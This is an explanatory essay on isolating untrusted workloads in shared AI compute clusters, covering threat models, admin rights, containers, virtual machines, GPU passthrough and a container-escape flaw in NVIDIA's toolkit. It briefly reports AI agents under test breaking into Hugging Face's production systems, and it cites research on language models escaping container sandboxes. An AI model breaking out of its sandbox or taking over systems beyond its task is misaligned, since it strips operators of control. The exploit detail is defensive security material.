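# Isolating untrusted workloads in shared AI compute clusters

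## What tenants of an AI cluster share, and who might attack whom

An AI compute cluster is a group of servers whose accelerators work together over fast networks. Accelerators are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Cloud companies and national supercomputing centres rent parts of such clusters to many customers, and large laboratories divide theirs among teams. A *tenant* is a customer, team or project that uses part of a cluster, and the *operator* is the organisation that runs it. Tenants should neither see nor affect one another. The mechanisms meant to ensure this are *isolation boundaries*. Each boundary has *trust assumptions*, which are the conditions that the people, programs and devices around it must meet for it to hold.

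Attackers could steal model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training data, new research methods and the settings companies use to adapt their models, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. The think tank also warns that accelerators are so scarce that customers may put quick access before security, and that newer cloud providers that specialise in AI may lack the mature security teams of large providers.

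The *kernel* is the core of an operating system, and it gives other programs memory, processor time and access to hardware. *Root* is full control of an operating system, including its drivers, network settings and all its users' files. A *container* is a packaged group of processes that has its own view of the system but shares the host's kernel with the other containers there. A *virtual machine* (VM) is a software-defined computer with its own kernel, and a *hypervisor* is the software that divides a physical server among virtual machines and keeps them apart. On *bare metal*, a tenant gets a whole physical server with no hypervisor beneath it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that most AI clouds give tenants bare-metal servers with root.

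### The parts of a cluster

According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the full version of DGX SuperPOD, a blueprint for a complete cluster, connects 576 DGX B300 servers with a total of 4,608 accelerators.

According to NVIDIA's specification, each server has eight B300 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, two CPUs and at least two terabytes of main memory. NVIDIA's NVLink connects the eight GPUs to each other. Eight network cards, one per GPU and each rated at 800 gigabits per second, connect the server to the other servers. Two more network cards, called DPUs (data processing units), each contain a small computer and connect the server to the storage and management networks. Eight local drives hold cached data, and the server comes with Ubuntu Linux, the GPU driver and software for running containers.

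The server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote maintenance. A BMC works independently of the operating system, even when the server is shut down, according to an alert that CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued with the National Security Agency. The BMC in a DGX B300 lets an administrator switch the server on or off, reset it, open its console and replace its firmware, the low-level software stored in its devices, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* describes updating firmware remotely through the BMC's network port. Whoever controls the BMC therefore works beneath any operating system the tenant installs, and having root access to the server does not protect the tenant.

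Several networks connect the servers, and Oracle distinguishes three in its GPU clusters. The accelerator interconnect is NVLink or an equivalent. The *back-end network* links accelerators in different servers and carries mainly RDMA (remote direct memory access) traffic, in which a network card moves data directly into another machine's memory, bypassing the operating system. The *front-end network* connects the servers to storage, other cloud services and the internet.

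In DGX SuperPOD, the servers are arranged in groups of 72. Within a group, traffic between network cards in matching positions crosses a single switch. All other back-end traffic goes through a second layer of switches that serves the whole cluster, so a tenant whose servers are in different groups sends its data through the same switches as other tenants. A fast storage network and an "in-band" network handle the front-end work. The in-band network carries users' logins, home directories and connections to outside code repositories.

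Another network, called "out-of-band", is reserved for the operator and connects to the management ports of servers, DPUs, switches, storage and rack power units. NVIDIA sees no case in which an ordinary user needs direct access to those ports. In the blueprint, this network shares physical Ethernet with the in-band network, where users log in. VXLAN separates the two by labelling their packets, so that they can use the same cables. Only the switch configuration therefore stops users from reaching the out-of-band network, from which someone could reflash every server.

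The *control plane* is the layer above the hardware, made up of the services that create, schedule and configure machines and jobs. NVIDIA's *Management Servers* specifies two machines for logins to Slurm, a program that queues jobs and assigns servers to them, and three for Kubernetes, which places containers across many machines. Two more run the cluster manager and connect to both the in-band and the out-of-band network, so an intruder on either machine could cross from one network to the other.

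The blueprint by itself suits an organisation with many users who broadly trust each other. NVIDIA's *NCP Software Reference Guide*, written for cloud companies, classes Slurm as a "single-tenant" platform. A cloud company adds another layer of services around the same hardware and sells access at several levels: bare servers or virtual machines, managed Kubernetes, or a finished platform for AI work. At each successive level, the operator runs more software for the tenant, and tenants may share more of it.

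### One training job

Suppose a tenant rents sixteen of these servers (128 accelerators) as bare metal from a cloud built along the lines of NVIDIA's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, and other customers rent the remaining 560. The tenant's job then interacts with the following components.

| What happens | Components involved | Who else uses them |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer signs in and requests sixteen servers | Identity service, control plane | All tenants, at the same time |
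| The operator boots the servers, checks them and installs the tenant's system | Boot server, BMCs, out-of-band network | The operator, for all tenants' servers |
| The operator joins the servers into a private environment | Network controller, switches | All tenants, at the same time |
| | DPUs and network cards | Earlier and later tenants of the same servers |
| The servers fetch the job's software | Container registry, front-end network | All tenants, at the same time |
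| The servers read the training data | Storage system and storage network | All tenants, at the same time |
| The accelerators compute | GPUs, processors, memory, NVLink, local drives | Earlier and later tenants of the same servers |
| The servers exchange results after each step | Back-end switches and cables | Other tenants, at the same time |
| The job saves checkpoints (copies of the half-trained model) | Storage system and storage network | All tenants, at the same time |
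| The servers report faults and workload | Monitoring service | All tenants, at the same time |
| The tenant returns the servers and the operator wipes them | Provisioning service | The next tenant gets the same hardware |

A *private environment* in this sense is the set of machines, networks and services that a tenant sees as its own cluster, regardless of the infrastructure underneath. The job has only the inside of its sixteen servers to itself, and only until the lease ends. Its most valuable product, the checkpoint, leaves those servers each time the job saves one.

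Other arrangements change some entries in the table. In NVIDIA's newer rack-scale systems, NVLink connects the servers in a rack, so two tenants in one rack share it too, and the operator has to partition another network. Tenants who rent virtual machines or containers on the same server also share its memory buses, caches and power supply. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* recommends giving each server a single tenant where possible, though it says bare metal costs the most, partly because the operator has more to clean between customers.

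### Who might attack whom

A *malicious tenant* rents machines to attack other tenants or the operator. It needs only an account and a means of payment, and it starts with root access on hardware connected to the shared networks. Oracle plans for customers who will try everything their network cards allow. It notes that InfiniBand, the supercomputing network it adapted for this purpose, came from a setting with many users, none of whom were expected to be hostile. NVIDIA builds its provisioning software for operators on the principle "The machine is untrustworthy", and the software monitors servers only from outside their operating systems.

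An *honest tenant whose account or software someone else has taken over* can do the same damage as a malicious one. Attackers usually get in through stolen passwords or poisoned software packages. The UK government's 2014 *Summary of Cloud Security Principles* covers both kinds of tenant in a single requirement, that separation should stop "one malicious or compromised consumer" from affecting another's service or data. An attack looks the same to other tenants in either case, though the operator's remedies differ. Checking who customers are before admitting them may keep out some criminals, but it doesn't help when a respectable university's key leaks.

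A *workload that misbehaves without its owner's intent* involves no human attacker. The everyday form is the "noisy neighbour", a job that floods the storage system or a switch and slows everyone else's jobs. AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out its own actions, have added a more serious form. Nanos and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Even if the operator knows who owns such a workload and trusts them, it can predict very little about what the workload will try.

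The last threat is *an operator who looks at tenants' data*, whether as company policy, through a curious employee or because an intruder has taken over the operator's systems. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for shielding AI work from the cloud that hosts it, assumes an attacker who controls the operating system and the hypervisor and can physically probe memory. It also assumes that the cluster's administrators keep their full powers over Kubernetes. Most boundaries between tenants don't protect against the operator, because the operator administers them. Bare metal reduces what the operator can see, which is one reason leading AI laboratories ask for it; they also generally limit the cloud's staff to read-only access, according to Nanos and colleagues. Even on bare metal, the operator still controls the BMC.

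One of these threats can also turn into another. A tenant who breaks into the control plane gains the operator's powers over the other tenants, leaving them only the protections designed to guard against a prying operator.

### Secrecy, integrity and availability

A boundary should protect three properties, and it can protect one without protecting the others. *Secrecy* means that outsiders cannot read a tenant's data, *integrity* that they cannot alter its data or computations, and *availability* that they cannot stop or slow its work. For the training job above, a copied checkpoint is a loss of secrecy, a tampered dataset a loss of integrity, and a congested switch a loss of availability. When all the accelerators must exchange results before the next step, congestion that slows one of them also holds up the other 127.

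*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how clouds run language models, gives examples of confidentiality, integrity and availability problems where tenants share accelerators. A malicious tenant can reconstruct other customers' prompts from shared stores of intermediate results. A faulty processor can pass wrong values into several tenants' workloads without raising an error, so integrity can fail without an attack. Competition for memory and power makes response times erratic.

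A network partition can prevent a neighbour from addressing a tenant's servers without guaranteeing availability, because the traffic of both still competes for the same switch. No technical boundary can guarantee availability against the operator, since whoever controls the infrastructure can turn it off. *EnclaveX* leaves denial of service out of its threat model for that reason. A tenant has to rely on its contract for protection against the operator denying it service.

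### The SemiAnalysis audit

Much of the public evidence on how real clouds handle these threats comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data-centre industry and rates GPU clouds under the name ClusterMAX. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for the next edition. Most of these providers were "neoclouds", the firm's word for newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. The team also examined, in less depth, many more providers that offered only single machines.

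The testers worked from the customer's side. They used a command-line tool to compare the software on each cluster with the oldest versions free of known faults. They also checked how the provider had configured networks, storage and monitoring, and in some cases wrote working attacks, partly with the help of AI models. They interviewed providers and their customers to learn about design decisions that a tenant cannot see. All the faults they published were already public, some for more than three years. When they demonstrated a full attack from one tenant on another, both tenants were their own. They notified every provider that had lent a cluster and set a 90-day deadline. They report that in each case they received written confirmation of a fix or verified one themselves. The findings therefore describe these clouds in mid-2026, before the fixes.

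Tests of this kind can show that a fault occurs in commercial service, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs. The firm tested the 25 providers that gave it a cluster, not a random sample, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* had rated 84 in November 2025. Providers willing to lend machines to a reviewer may be more careful than the rest, but they may also set up test machines less carefully than usual. One blamed a missing security key on its rush to get the test machines ready. The team also moved from version checks to full audits during the four months, so the depth of testing varied. Although the article's title includes the word "most", the article largely reports individual cases and doesn't count how many of the 25 providers had each fault. It leaves nearly all of them unnamed, apart from Microsoft's Azure and CoreWeave, whose software versions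 it compares, so outsiders can neither repeat the tests nor hear the providers' side.

A test that found no faults would also prove little. Testers who look only for known faults, with only a tenant's access, cannot find unknown faults or tell whether anyone has already exploited the known ones.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells research on this industry, reserves the end of the article for subscribers and promotes its own testing tool in the text. When providers were slow to respond or hostile, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors about the problems, which gives rated companies a reason to stay on good terms with it. However, a page where CoreWeave advertises its own top rating includes a statement that no part of SemiAnalysis's pay from clients depends on the ratings it gives.

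## What it means to give a tenant administrative rights

A large cluster runs thousands of operating systems, and root on one of them gives no control over the rest. A provider that offers "admin access" may mean root on a physical server, root in a virtual machine, or the administrator's role in a Kubernetes cluster, which does not by itself give control of any operating system. The danger to other tenants depends on what the tenant administers and what underlying infrastructure it shares with them.

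### Why an ordinary account is not enough

Part of a GPU's driver runs inside the kernel as a *kernel module*, which is code that root can add to a running kernel. Containers on one server share its kernel, so they also share one version of the driver. If a team's training software needs a newer driver, the team must either persuade the server's administrator to upgrade it or have administrative rights on the server.

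Profiling tools, which record where a program spends its time, raise the same problem. They read hardware counters that operators often restrict because the counters can also reveal what other tenants are doing. *CoreWeave*, a SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that expert users complain that many CPU and GPU profiling tools do not work on CoreWeave by default. Systemd, the program that runs background services on most Linux systems, does not work there by default either, so some users keep those services running in terminal sessions instead.

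In Kubernetes, many AI tools install *custom resource definitions*, which add new kinds of object to the whole cluster. A cluster can hold only one definition under each name, so tenants who need incompatible versions of a tool conflict. Laboratories also want to control their own scheduler. Leading ones keep a long backlog of low-priority experiments to fill any server that the main training run leaves idle, according to the same review, and they want to rank those jobs themselves.

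### An account or a namespace on a shared system

On a conventional supercomputer, users have ordinary accounts and submit jobs to queues that many projects share. A user can change their own files and processes and install software in their own directory, but the kernel blocks anything more. Only the centre's staff have root. Supercomputing centres usually work this way, and they avoid virtual machines to keep direct access to the hardware, as di Maria, Gamboni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infrastructure as a Service with Strong Tenant Separation on a Supercomputer*. The arrangement fails if a user gains root through a flaw in the kernel.

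A *namespace* is a named section of a Kubernetes cluster. According to Kubernetes' own guide, *Multi-tenancy*, namespaces let tenants use the same names without clashing, and operators can attach access rules, quotas and network policies to each one. Google Cloud distinguishes the administrator of one namespace, who manages that tenant's users, from the cluster administrator, who can change any policy for any tenant. Custom resource definitions and storage classes belong to the cluster as a whole, so a namespace's administrator should not be able to change them.

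Some controls between namespaces do nothing until the operator sets them up. By default, any container can connect to any other in the cluster, and the cluster's name service answers lookups about every namespace. Network policies can block these connections, but they have no effect unless the cluster's network software supports them. Containers from different tenants may also share a server and its kernel. A container escape (a break-out from the container to the host) then exposes the other tenants on that server.

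An operator can reserve servers for one tenant with *taints*, marks that keep away any container without a matching *toleration*. But tenants can write their own containers' tolerations, and Google Cloud warns that a malicious tenant could add the ones needed to run on a neighbour's servers. Even if the reservation holds, all the servers share one control plane. Each server runs a *kubelet*, a program that starts containers when the control plane instructs it to, and a skilled attacker who escapes from a container could use the kubelet's permissions to reach workloads on other servers.

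### A private control plane, over shared or dedicated servers

Some operators use tools such as vCluster to give each tenant a separate Kubernetes control plane, called a virtual cluster. In the operator's cluster, it is just another application in a namespace, according to *Understanding Multi-tenancy* (Cloud Native Computing Foundation, 2025). It has its own database and its own API server, the program that receives every command to the cluster. The tenant is a full administrator inside the virtual cluster and can create custom resource definitions and cluster-wide roles there.

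The operator decides separately which machines run the tenant's containers. Kubernetes calls these machines nodes, and vCluster's *Architecture* describes two main options. With *shared nodes*, a component called the syncer copies the tenant's requests into a namespace on the operator's cluster. That cluster then starts the containers on nodes that other tenants may be using. With *private nodes*, the nodes join the tenant's own control plane directly and run only that tenant's containers. Each tenant also has its own network and storage software.

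A tenant uses the same administrator commands whether or not it shares nodes with other tenants, but on shared nodes its containers are no better isolated from theirs than in a plain namespace. vCluster therefore rules out shared nodes for untrusted tenants who can run code of their choice. InfoQ (2025) likewise notes that operators of virtual clusters on shared servers must still configure data and network isolation themselves.

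NVIDIA gives cloud companies a similar rule. Each tenant that can send commands to a Kubernetes control plane must have its own, and each worker node must belong to exactly one tenant. But NVIDIA's guidance defines a worker node as a virtual machine, so two tenants' nodes can run on the same physical server. NVIDIA calls this a trade-off between using the hardware fully and isolating workloads, and it wants operators to be able to reserve pools of servers for a single tenant. It also allows several tenants' control planes to run on the same physical hosts, in separate virtual machines. "Dedicated nodes" in a contract can therefore mean a dedicated kernel or a dedicated server, and a customer needs to ask which.

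NVIDIA's *Overview* for Run:ai, the company's software for managing AI workloads, assigns each outside organisation its own Kubernetes cluster and recommends namespaces only for teams that trust one another. All the tenants still share one central Run:ai control plane, and the operator has to separate their servers, networks and storage by other means.

### CoreWeave's move away from namespaces

CoreWeave started with the weaker design. Its customers typically worked in a single namespace each, according to *Namespace Management* in CoreWeave's older documentation. The company used vCluster's software to give them separate control planes over shared servers. In *How CoreWeave and Loft Labs Leverage vCluster to Run Virtual Clusters*, CoreWeave's Jacobs (2023) reported more than 3,000 Kubernetes clusters on 5,000 bare-metal servers. He said the design improved security because CoreWeave ran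 the control planes apart from customers' workloads, so a faulty job could not disturb them.

Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis disagreed in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*. They judged the old service insecure because researchers were publishing new container escapes every month, mostly in GPU drivers and the software that connects containers to GPUs. Even with separate control planes, an attacker who escaped could reach other customers on the same server and perhaps move on to other servers in the cluster.

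vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) accepts that criticism. Separate control planes let CoreWeave's customers choose their own Kubernetes versions and upgrade when they liked, but the only defences beyond the containers themselves were network policies and *admission control*, which checks each container against the operator's rules before it starts. The company sells private nodes, generally available since August 2025, so it profits from this conclusion. Still, the conclusion also counts against shared nodes, its own default, and agrees with the Kubernetes project's guide. None of these writers reports an actual attack on CoreWeave's old service.

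CoreWeave now gives each tenant its own Kubernetes cluster, on bare-metal servers that no other customer uses at the same time. It is unclear when this changed. Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that it had happened a couple of years earlier, but Jacobs described the shared design as current in December 2023. The company may have moved its customers over gradually.

### Root in a virtual machine and on bare metal

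A tenant with root in a virtual machine can usually replace the machine's kernel, but does not control the hypervisor, which sets what memory, devices and network connections the machine gets. NVIDIA expects the hypervisor to stop tenants from reading traces of each other's data in memory and processor caches, and from starving each other of resources. NVIDIA thinks virtual machines suit most computing needs. Nebius, a competitor of CoreWeave, uses them even for customers who rent whole eight-GPU servers, according to SemiAnalysis.

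On bare metal, the tenant's kernel controls the physical devices directly. Root can load a driver for any of them and may be able to rewrite their firmware, so the operator has to enforce separation outside the tenant's operating system, in the switches, the DPUs and the management network. CoreWeave's *Nimbus* describes how the company sets each tenant's network rules on the DPU, which CoreWeave claims provides the isolation of virtual machines without using them. Nanos and colleagues report in their review of CoreWeave that it also disables both connections between a server's operating system and its maintenance computer, the BMC.

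### A tenant on a Cray supercomputer

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) rents out part of Alps, its HPE Cray EX supercomputer, as bare metal to the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI). PSI is a research centre that serves about 80 groups of users. Its data centre is full and cannot house the computing that its upgraded X-ray source needs. PSI initially asked for about 100 CPU servers and ten servers with four Grace Hopper processors each. It wanted to run them as if they were in its own building, with its own user accounts, monitoring and Slurm scheduler. Di Maria and colleagues, who work at the two institutions, say that a commercial cloud would have cost far too much.

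PSI has root on its servers, which run without a hypervisor. To attach a server, CSCS assigns the switch ports it is plugged into, up to four, to a virtual network reserved for PSI. PSI cannot change the switches. This separation keeps its engineers out of the rest of the system, which is why CSCS grants them high-level rights on the servers. The available Cray storage could not keep tenants apart, so PSI received its own file system.

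PSI's engineers also need to reboot servers and install system images. HPE's management software does both, but its operator accounts have access to the whole supercomputer. CSCS at first handled PSI's requests by ticket, then wrote a tool called Manta, which passes on only a limited set of commands, and only for servers that carry the tenant's label. Even with root, PSI could not choose its Linux distribution. The management software supported only HPE's version of SUSE Linux with a custom kernel, so PSI could not reuse the installation tools it had built for Red Hat's distribution.

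PSI had these rights for a time before CSCS finished separating the network. In the meantime, the two institutions relied on a written agreement on what PSI's staff could do on the servers and how CSCS would monitor them. That was reasonable between long-standing partners with a common funding agency, but a commercial cloud could hardly rely on such a promise from a new customer. Di Maria and colleagues describe the final network separation as complete, but report no attempt to break it.

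### One test at every level

The table shows what should happen when a tenant tries to load a kernel module, change its network card's settings or list the machines it can see, if the operator has configured everything correctly. A *privileged container* runs with nearly all the powers of root on the host.

| What the tenant has | Load a kernel module | Change the network card's settings | List machines |
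|---|---|---|---|
| Account on a batch system | No | No | Servers in the shared queues |
| Namespace on a shared cluster | No, provided the operator blocks privileged containers | No, on the same condition | Its own containers, and other tenants' services unless the operator restricts name lookups |
| Private control plane, shared servers | No, on the same condition | No, on the same condition | Its own virtual cluster |
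| Private control plane, dedicated servers | Yes, if it can run privileged containers | Yes, if it can run privileged containers | Its own servers |
| Root in a virtual machine | Yes, in its own kernel | Only on the card, real or virtual, that the hypervisor assigns | Its own machines |
| Root on bare metal | Yes, in the server's only kernel | Yes, except for functions the operator has locked | Its own servers |

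In the second and third rows, a privileged container would give a tenant root on a server that it shares with others. Operators can use admission control to reject such containers, but some do not. Nanos and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no rule against them on the cluster where OpenAI's agents took control in July 2026.

The last column depends on the operator's configuration at every level. On one provider's virtual cluster over shared nodes, SemiAnalysis's testers could read the names of other tenants' namespaces and the labels of the servers, which was a first step towards the cross-tenant attack they later demonstrated. On another provider's InfiniBand network, a standard query returned 532 machines and other endpoints, and some of the names identified other customers. The provider had created a separate partition but left the default one active. On a third cluster, the testers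 had root on four servers and could find 80 machines on the back-end network. In both network cases, the boundary that failed was outside the servers, so root did not cause the fault.

### The argument over bare metal

Supporters of bare metal claim that it is faster. CoreWeave promises better performance and lower latency because no virtualisation layer competes for the hardware, but it gives no measurements. Di Maria and colleagues cite studies from 2018 to 2022 that found clouds slower than supercomputers for demanding scientific work, and they blame slower network hardware as well as virtualisation. Those studies don't show how much speed an AI cloud loses today when it puts a whole GPU server inside one virtual machine. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave charges roughly 10 to 15 percent more per GPU-hour than Nebius and similar rivals, but they attribute the premium to its monitoring,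 repairs and support as well as to bare metal.

A second argument for bare metal is that the tenant has no neighbours on its server. A virtual machine that fills the whole server, as at Nebius, also has none, so a customer worried only about neighbours can ask for a dedicated server and accept a hypervisor.

Bare metal has a clearer advantage against a prying operator, because there is no hypervisor from which to read the tenant's memory. But the operator may have other ways in. One provider in SemiAnalysis's 2026 tests kept a key that gave it root access to every server in the cluster without a password. A tenant who wants to keep the operator out has to check for such keys and remove them, though the operator may need some of them for repairs.

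The argument against bare metal is that it gives the tenant control of the hardware. NVIDIA configures its DPUs by default to treat the server's administrator as trusted, and Nanos and colleagues point out that in a GPU cloud the administrator is often the tenant the operator is trying to contain. If the operator keeps those settings, a tenant can tamper with the DPU, which enforces the network rules, and the changes can outlast the rental. A hypervisor can block the tenant's access to the DPU's controls entirely. It also lets the operator replace a broken machine more quickly, whereas CoreWeave had to write its own software to repair and reassign physical servers.

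The tenant who rents a bare-metal server gets most of the benefits of administrative rights, while the operator and the next tenant bear most of the risk. Operators can reduce that risk by blocking the server's access to its BMC and to the DPU's controls, and by preventing tenants from rewriting firmware. Training jobs rarely need any of this access, so most tenants lose little. They lose more from restrictions inside the operating system, as the complaints about CoreWeave's missing profiling tools show.

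## Containers and virtual machines as boundaries between tenants

An operator that puts several tenants on one server separates them with containers, virtual machines or both. Managed AI services often share servers among customers because a customer running one model or notebook rarely needs eight GPUs.

### What a container depends on

A program in a container is an ordinary process on the host. To open a file, send a packet or start another program, it makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel. The kernel shows each container only its own files, processes and network connections, limits its memory and processor time, and blocks requests the container is not allowed to make. Because all containers on a server share the kernel, a programming error in any part of the kernel they can reach may let one of them corrupt the kernel's memory and take over the host.

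Operators can limit what a container can reach by filtering system calls and withholding *capabilities*, the separate privileges that make up root's authority in Linux. Containers that use a GPU still need access to the GPU driver, which adds a large body of code to the host's kernel.

Separation also depends on privileged programs around the kernel. Before a container starts, a container runtime unpacks the container's *image* (the file that holds its software), sets up the container's view of the system and attaches its devices. The runtime usually does this as root, using files the tenant supplied. Other privileged programs handle the tenant's files later. In 2026 the copy command in Docker, a widely used set of container tools, had a flaw that let a malicious container run code as root on the host. Nanos and colleagues found an affected version of Docker at a provider they had rated Bronze.

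### What a virtual machine depends on

In a virtual machine, or guest, the tenant's programs make system calls to the tenant's own kernel. The processor runs the guest's instructions directly but translates its memory addresses twice. The guest's kernel maps each program's addresses to what it treats as physical memory. The hypervisor's tables then map those addresses to the server's real memory and keep the guest out of its neighbours' memory. When the guest does something the processor cannot complete alone, such as sending a command to an emulated disk, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor.

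Most Linux clouds use KVM, a hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, wrote that almost all large cloud and hosting providers outside Azure ran on it. KVM manages the processor and memory, while a separate program on the host, often QEMU, emulates the virtual machine's devices. Many of these devices follow a standard called *virtio*, in which the guest and host exchange requests through shared memory.

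Attackers study each of these parts. The security company STAR Labs won the top prize at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2025 with an escape from a major hypervisor. According to its *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), the team considered attacking the imitation devices, the host's side of virtio, and nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. It chose the imitation devices because they receive the most attacker-controlled input relative to the amount of code. Wilhelm's own escape used a flaw in KVM's code for AMD processors. To his knowledge, it was the first publicly described KVM breakout that needed no flaw in QEMU or a similar program.

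The processor must also keep guests apart. Since 2018, researchers have used Spectre and related flaws to show that a program can sometimes infer a neighbour's data from how that data affects the timing of shared caches. Hypervisors can reduce such leaks, usually with some loss of speed, but the guests still share the same circuits.

### User-space kernels and microVMs

Some designs fall between the ordinary container and the full virtual machine. gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program in *user space*, without the privileges of the host's kernel. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those calls can reach. gVisor slows programs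 that make many system calls, and some software does not run on it at all.

A *microVM* is a virtual machine with few emulated devices, so it starts quickly and gives attackers less to target. Firecracker, the best-known program for running microVMs, runs in user space and uses KVM. A companion program called the jailer confines the Firecracker process in case a guest breaks out, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026). Kata Containers runs each container or group of containers in a small virtual machine, so each tenant gets its own kernel and operators can keep their container tools.

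*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large providers of AI inference typically use microVMs or user-space kernels, while much open-source software for AI agents relies on plain Docker containers.

These designs have flaws too. The AWS bulletin describes a flaw in the jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. AWS later fixed another flaw, which Anthropic had reported, in an optional way of connecting Firecracker's virtual devices that was off by default.

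The choice of boundary also determines whose GPU driver the tenant's programs use.

| Boundary | Kernel that answers the tenant's programs | GPU driver |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's |
| gVisor | gVisor, which passes some requests to the host's kernel | The host's, to which gVisor forwards GPU commands |
| MicroVM | The tenant's own | The tenant's own, where the microVM supports a directly attached GPU |
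| Full virtual machine with its own GPU | The tenant's own | The tenant's own |

gVisor therefore protects a GPU workload's neighbours less well than the neighbours of an ordinary web program. A flaw in the host's GPU driver can still be within a tenant's reach.

### Passing a GPU through to a virtual machine

A hypervisor can imitate a simple network card, but an imitation GPU would be far too slow for training. Operators instead use *passthrough*, in which the hypervisor detaches a physical GPU from the host and gives one guest direct access to its controls. The guest loads its own driver and sends most commands to the GPU without going through the hypervisor.

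This is dangerous because a GPU reads and writes the server's main memory by itself. A tenant with root controls the driver and can instruct the GPU to write to any address, including one that belongs to the hypervisor or another tenant. The processor's memory tables do not stop this because the request comes from the GPU.

The *IOMMU* (input–output memory management unit) prevents the GPU from accessing memory outside the guest's. It sits between devices and main memory and keeps a table of the addresses each device may use. The hypervisor lists only the guest's memory in the GPU's table. When the GPU tries to access an address, the IOMMU translates it into the physical location, or blocks the request if the table has no entry for that address.

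Devices that share a PCIe switch, the component that connects cards inside a server, may be able to exchange data without going through the IOMMU. Operators can configure the switch to send this traffic through the IOMMU, but that slows the direct transfers between GPUs and network cards that training relies on. Alternatively, they can assign all the devices behind a switch to the same tenant. The IOMMU protects only main memory, so attacks through the GPU's own memory need other defences.

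Hedgehog, a company that sells network software for AI clouds, rejects virtual machines for GPU clusters. According to its *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't*, virtual machines need the IOMMU switched off for GPU performance, which breaks memory isolation. As a general claim, this conflicts with how passthrough works. The addresses that the guest's driver gives the GPU use the guest's own numbering, and they point to the wrong places in the server's memory unless the IOMMU translates them. VFIO, the Linux kernel's standard framework for passthrough, relies on that translation, so switching off the IOMMU would normally stop a GPU virtual machine from working.

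The claim may come from tuning advice for bare-metal servers, where operators sometimes disable the IOMMU so that GPUs and network cards can exchange data directly. This is less risky there because no other tenant is using the server. Hedgehog's post gives no measurements, and the company benefits if customers accept the post's conclusion that the network is the strongest boundary left.

### A container escape through NVIDIA's toolkit

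The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPUs and driver on their host, and many managed AI services depend on it. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2025-23266, severity 9.0 out of 10) that let a tenant gain root access to the host just by supplying a container image.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the vulnerability to a *hook*, a program that the container runtime starts at a set point in a container's life. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit used one to give containers the right libraries for CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs. The hook ran on the host with high privileges, just before the container started. By default, hooks of this type inherit the container image's *environment variables*, which are named settings that influence how programs behave. Because the tenant writes the image, the tenant could choose settings for the operator's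 privileged program.

Linux has a setting that makes a program load an extra library when it starts. The hook accepted this setting from the image and started in the directory that held the container's files, so it could load a library that the tenant had supplied. The tenant's code then ran with the hook's privileges. The attack did not require a kernel flaw or memory corruption.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit by stopping variables that the container controls from reaching the hook. Cluster operators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the hook instead. Versions up to 1.17.7 were vulnerable, but those before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode of operation. Sources disagree about the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's package for installing the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as affected, but a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international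 financial centre, lists it as the fixed version. Cluster operators should therefore check the version of the toolkit itself.

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA at Pwn2Own Berlin on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the details two days later. Nanos and colleagues date the publication to "early 2025", which is several months too early.

The 2026 retest used a harmless version of the attack, an image whose library only left a marker and recorded which program had loaded it. The marker appeared on machines from several providers, so these providers were still running a vulnerable toolkit up to a year after the fix. The test escaped the container and gained root on the host machine.

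That machine was a virtual machine, and the testers did not try to break out of it. They call the result a good example of layered security, but it shows only that the attack on the toolkit did not by itself escape the virtual machine. A summary near the start of their article says the team broke out of "containers and VMs", but the detailed account of these tests describes escapes from containers only.

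### Testing the case for virtual machines

Many security researchers now argue that containers do not fully isolate tenants, so operators should separate tenants with virtual machines. The argument depends on claims about the kernel, operators and hypervisors.

Few dispute that tenants in containers share a kernel, so one flaw can expose them all. A group of Linux flaws called Dirty Frag provided a test of this in May 2026, letting an ordinary user become root by changing the kernel's in-memory copies of files. In the forum post *Dirty Frag*, ShivamNayak11 reported that a Firecracker microVM withstood the attack even with a deliberately unpatched kernel. That fits the design, since a guest has its own kernel with its own copies of files. But the writer's company sells microVM sandboxes, and the test covered only this attack.

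*The kernel has more flaws than operators can patch in time.* Serious kernel flaws in 2026 included Dirty Frag, Copy Fail and Fragnesia. The security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 published kernel vulnerabilities since the start of the year, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. That number overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign identifiers to a wide range of bug fixes, and a tenant in a container can use only a fraction of those flaws to escape.

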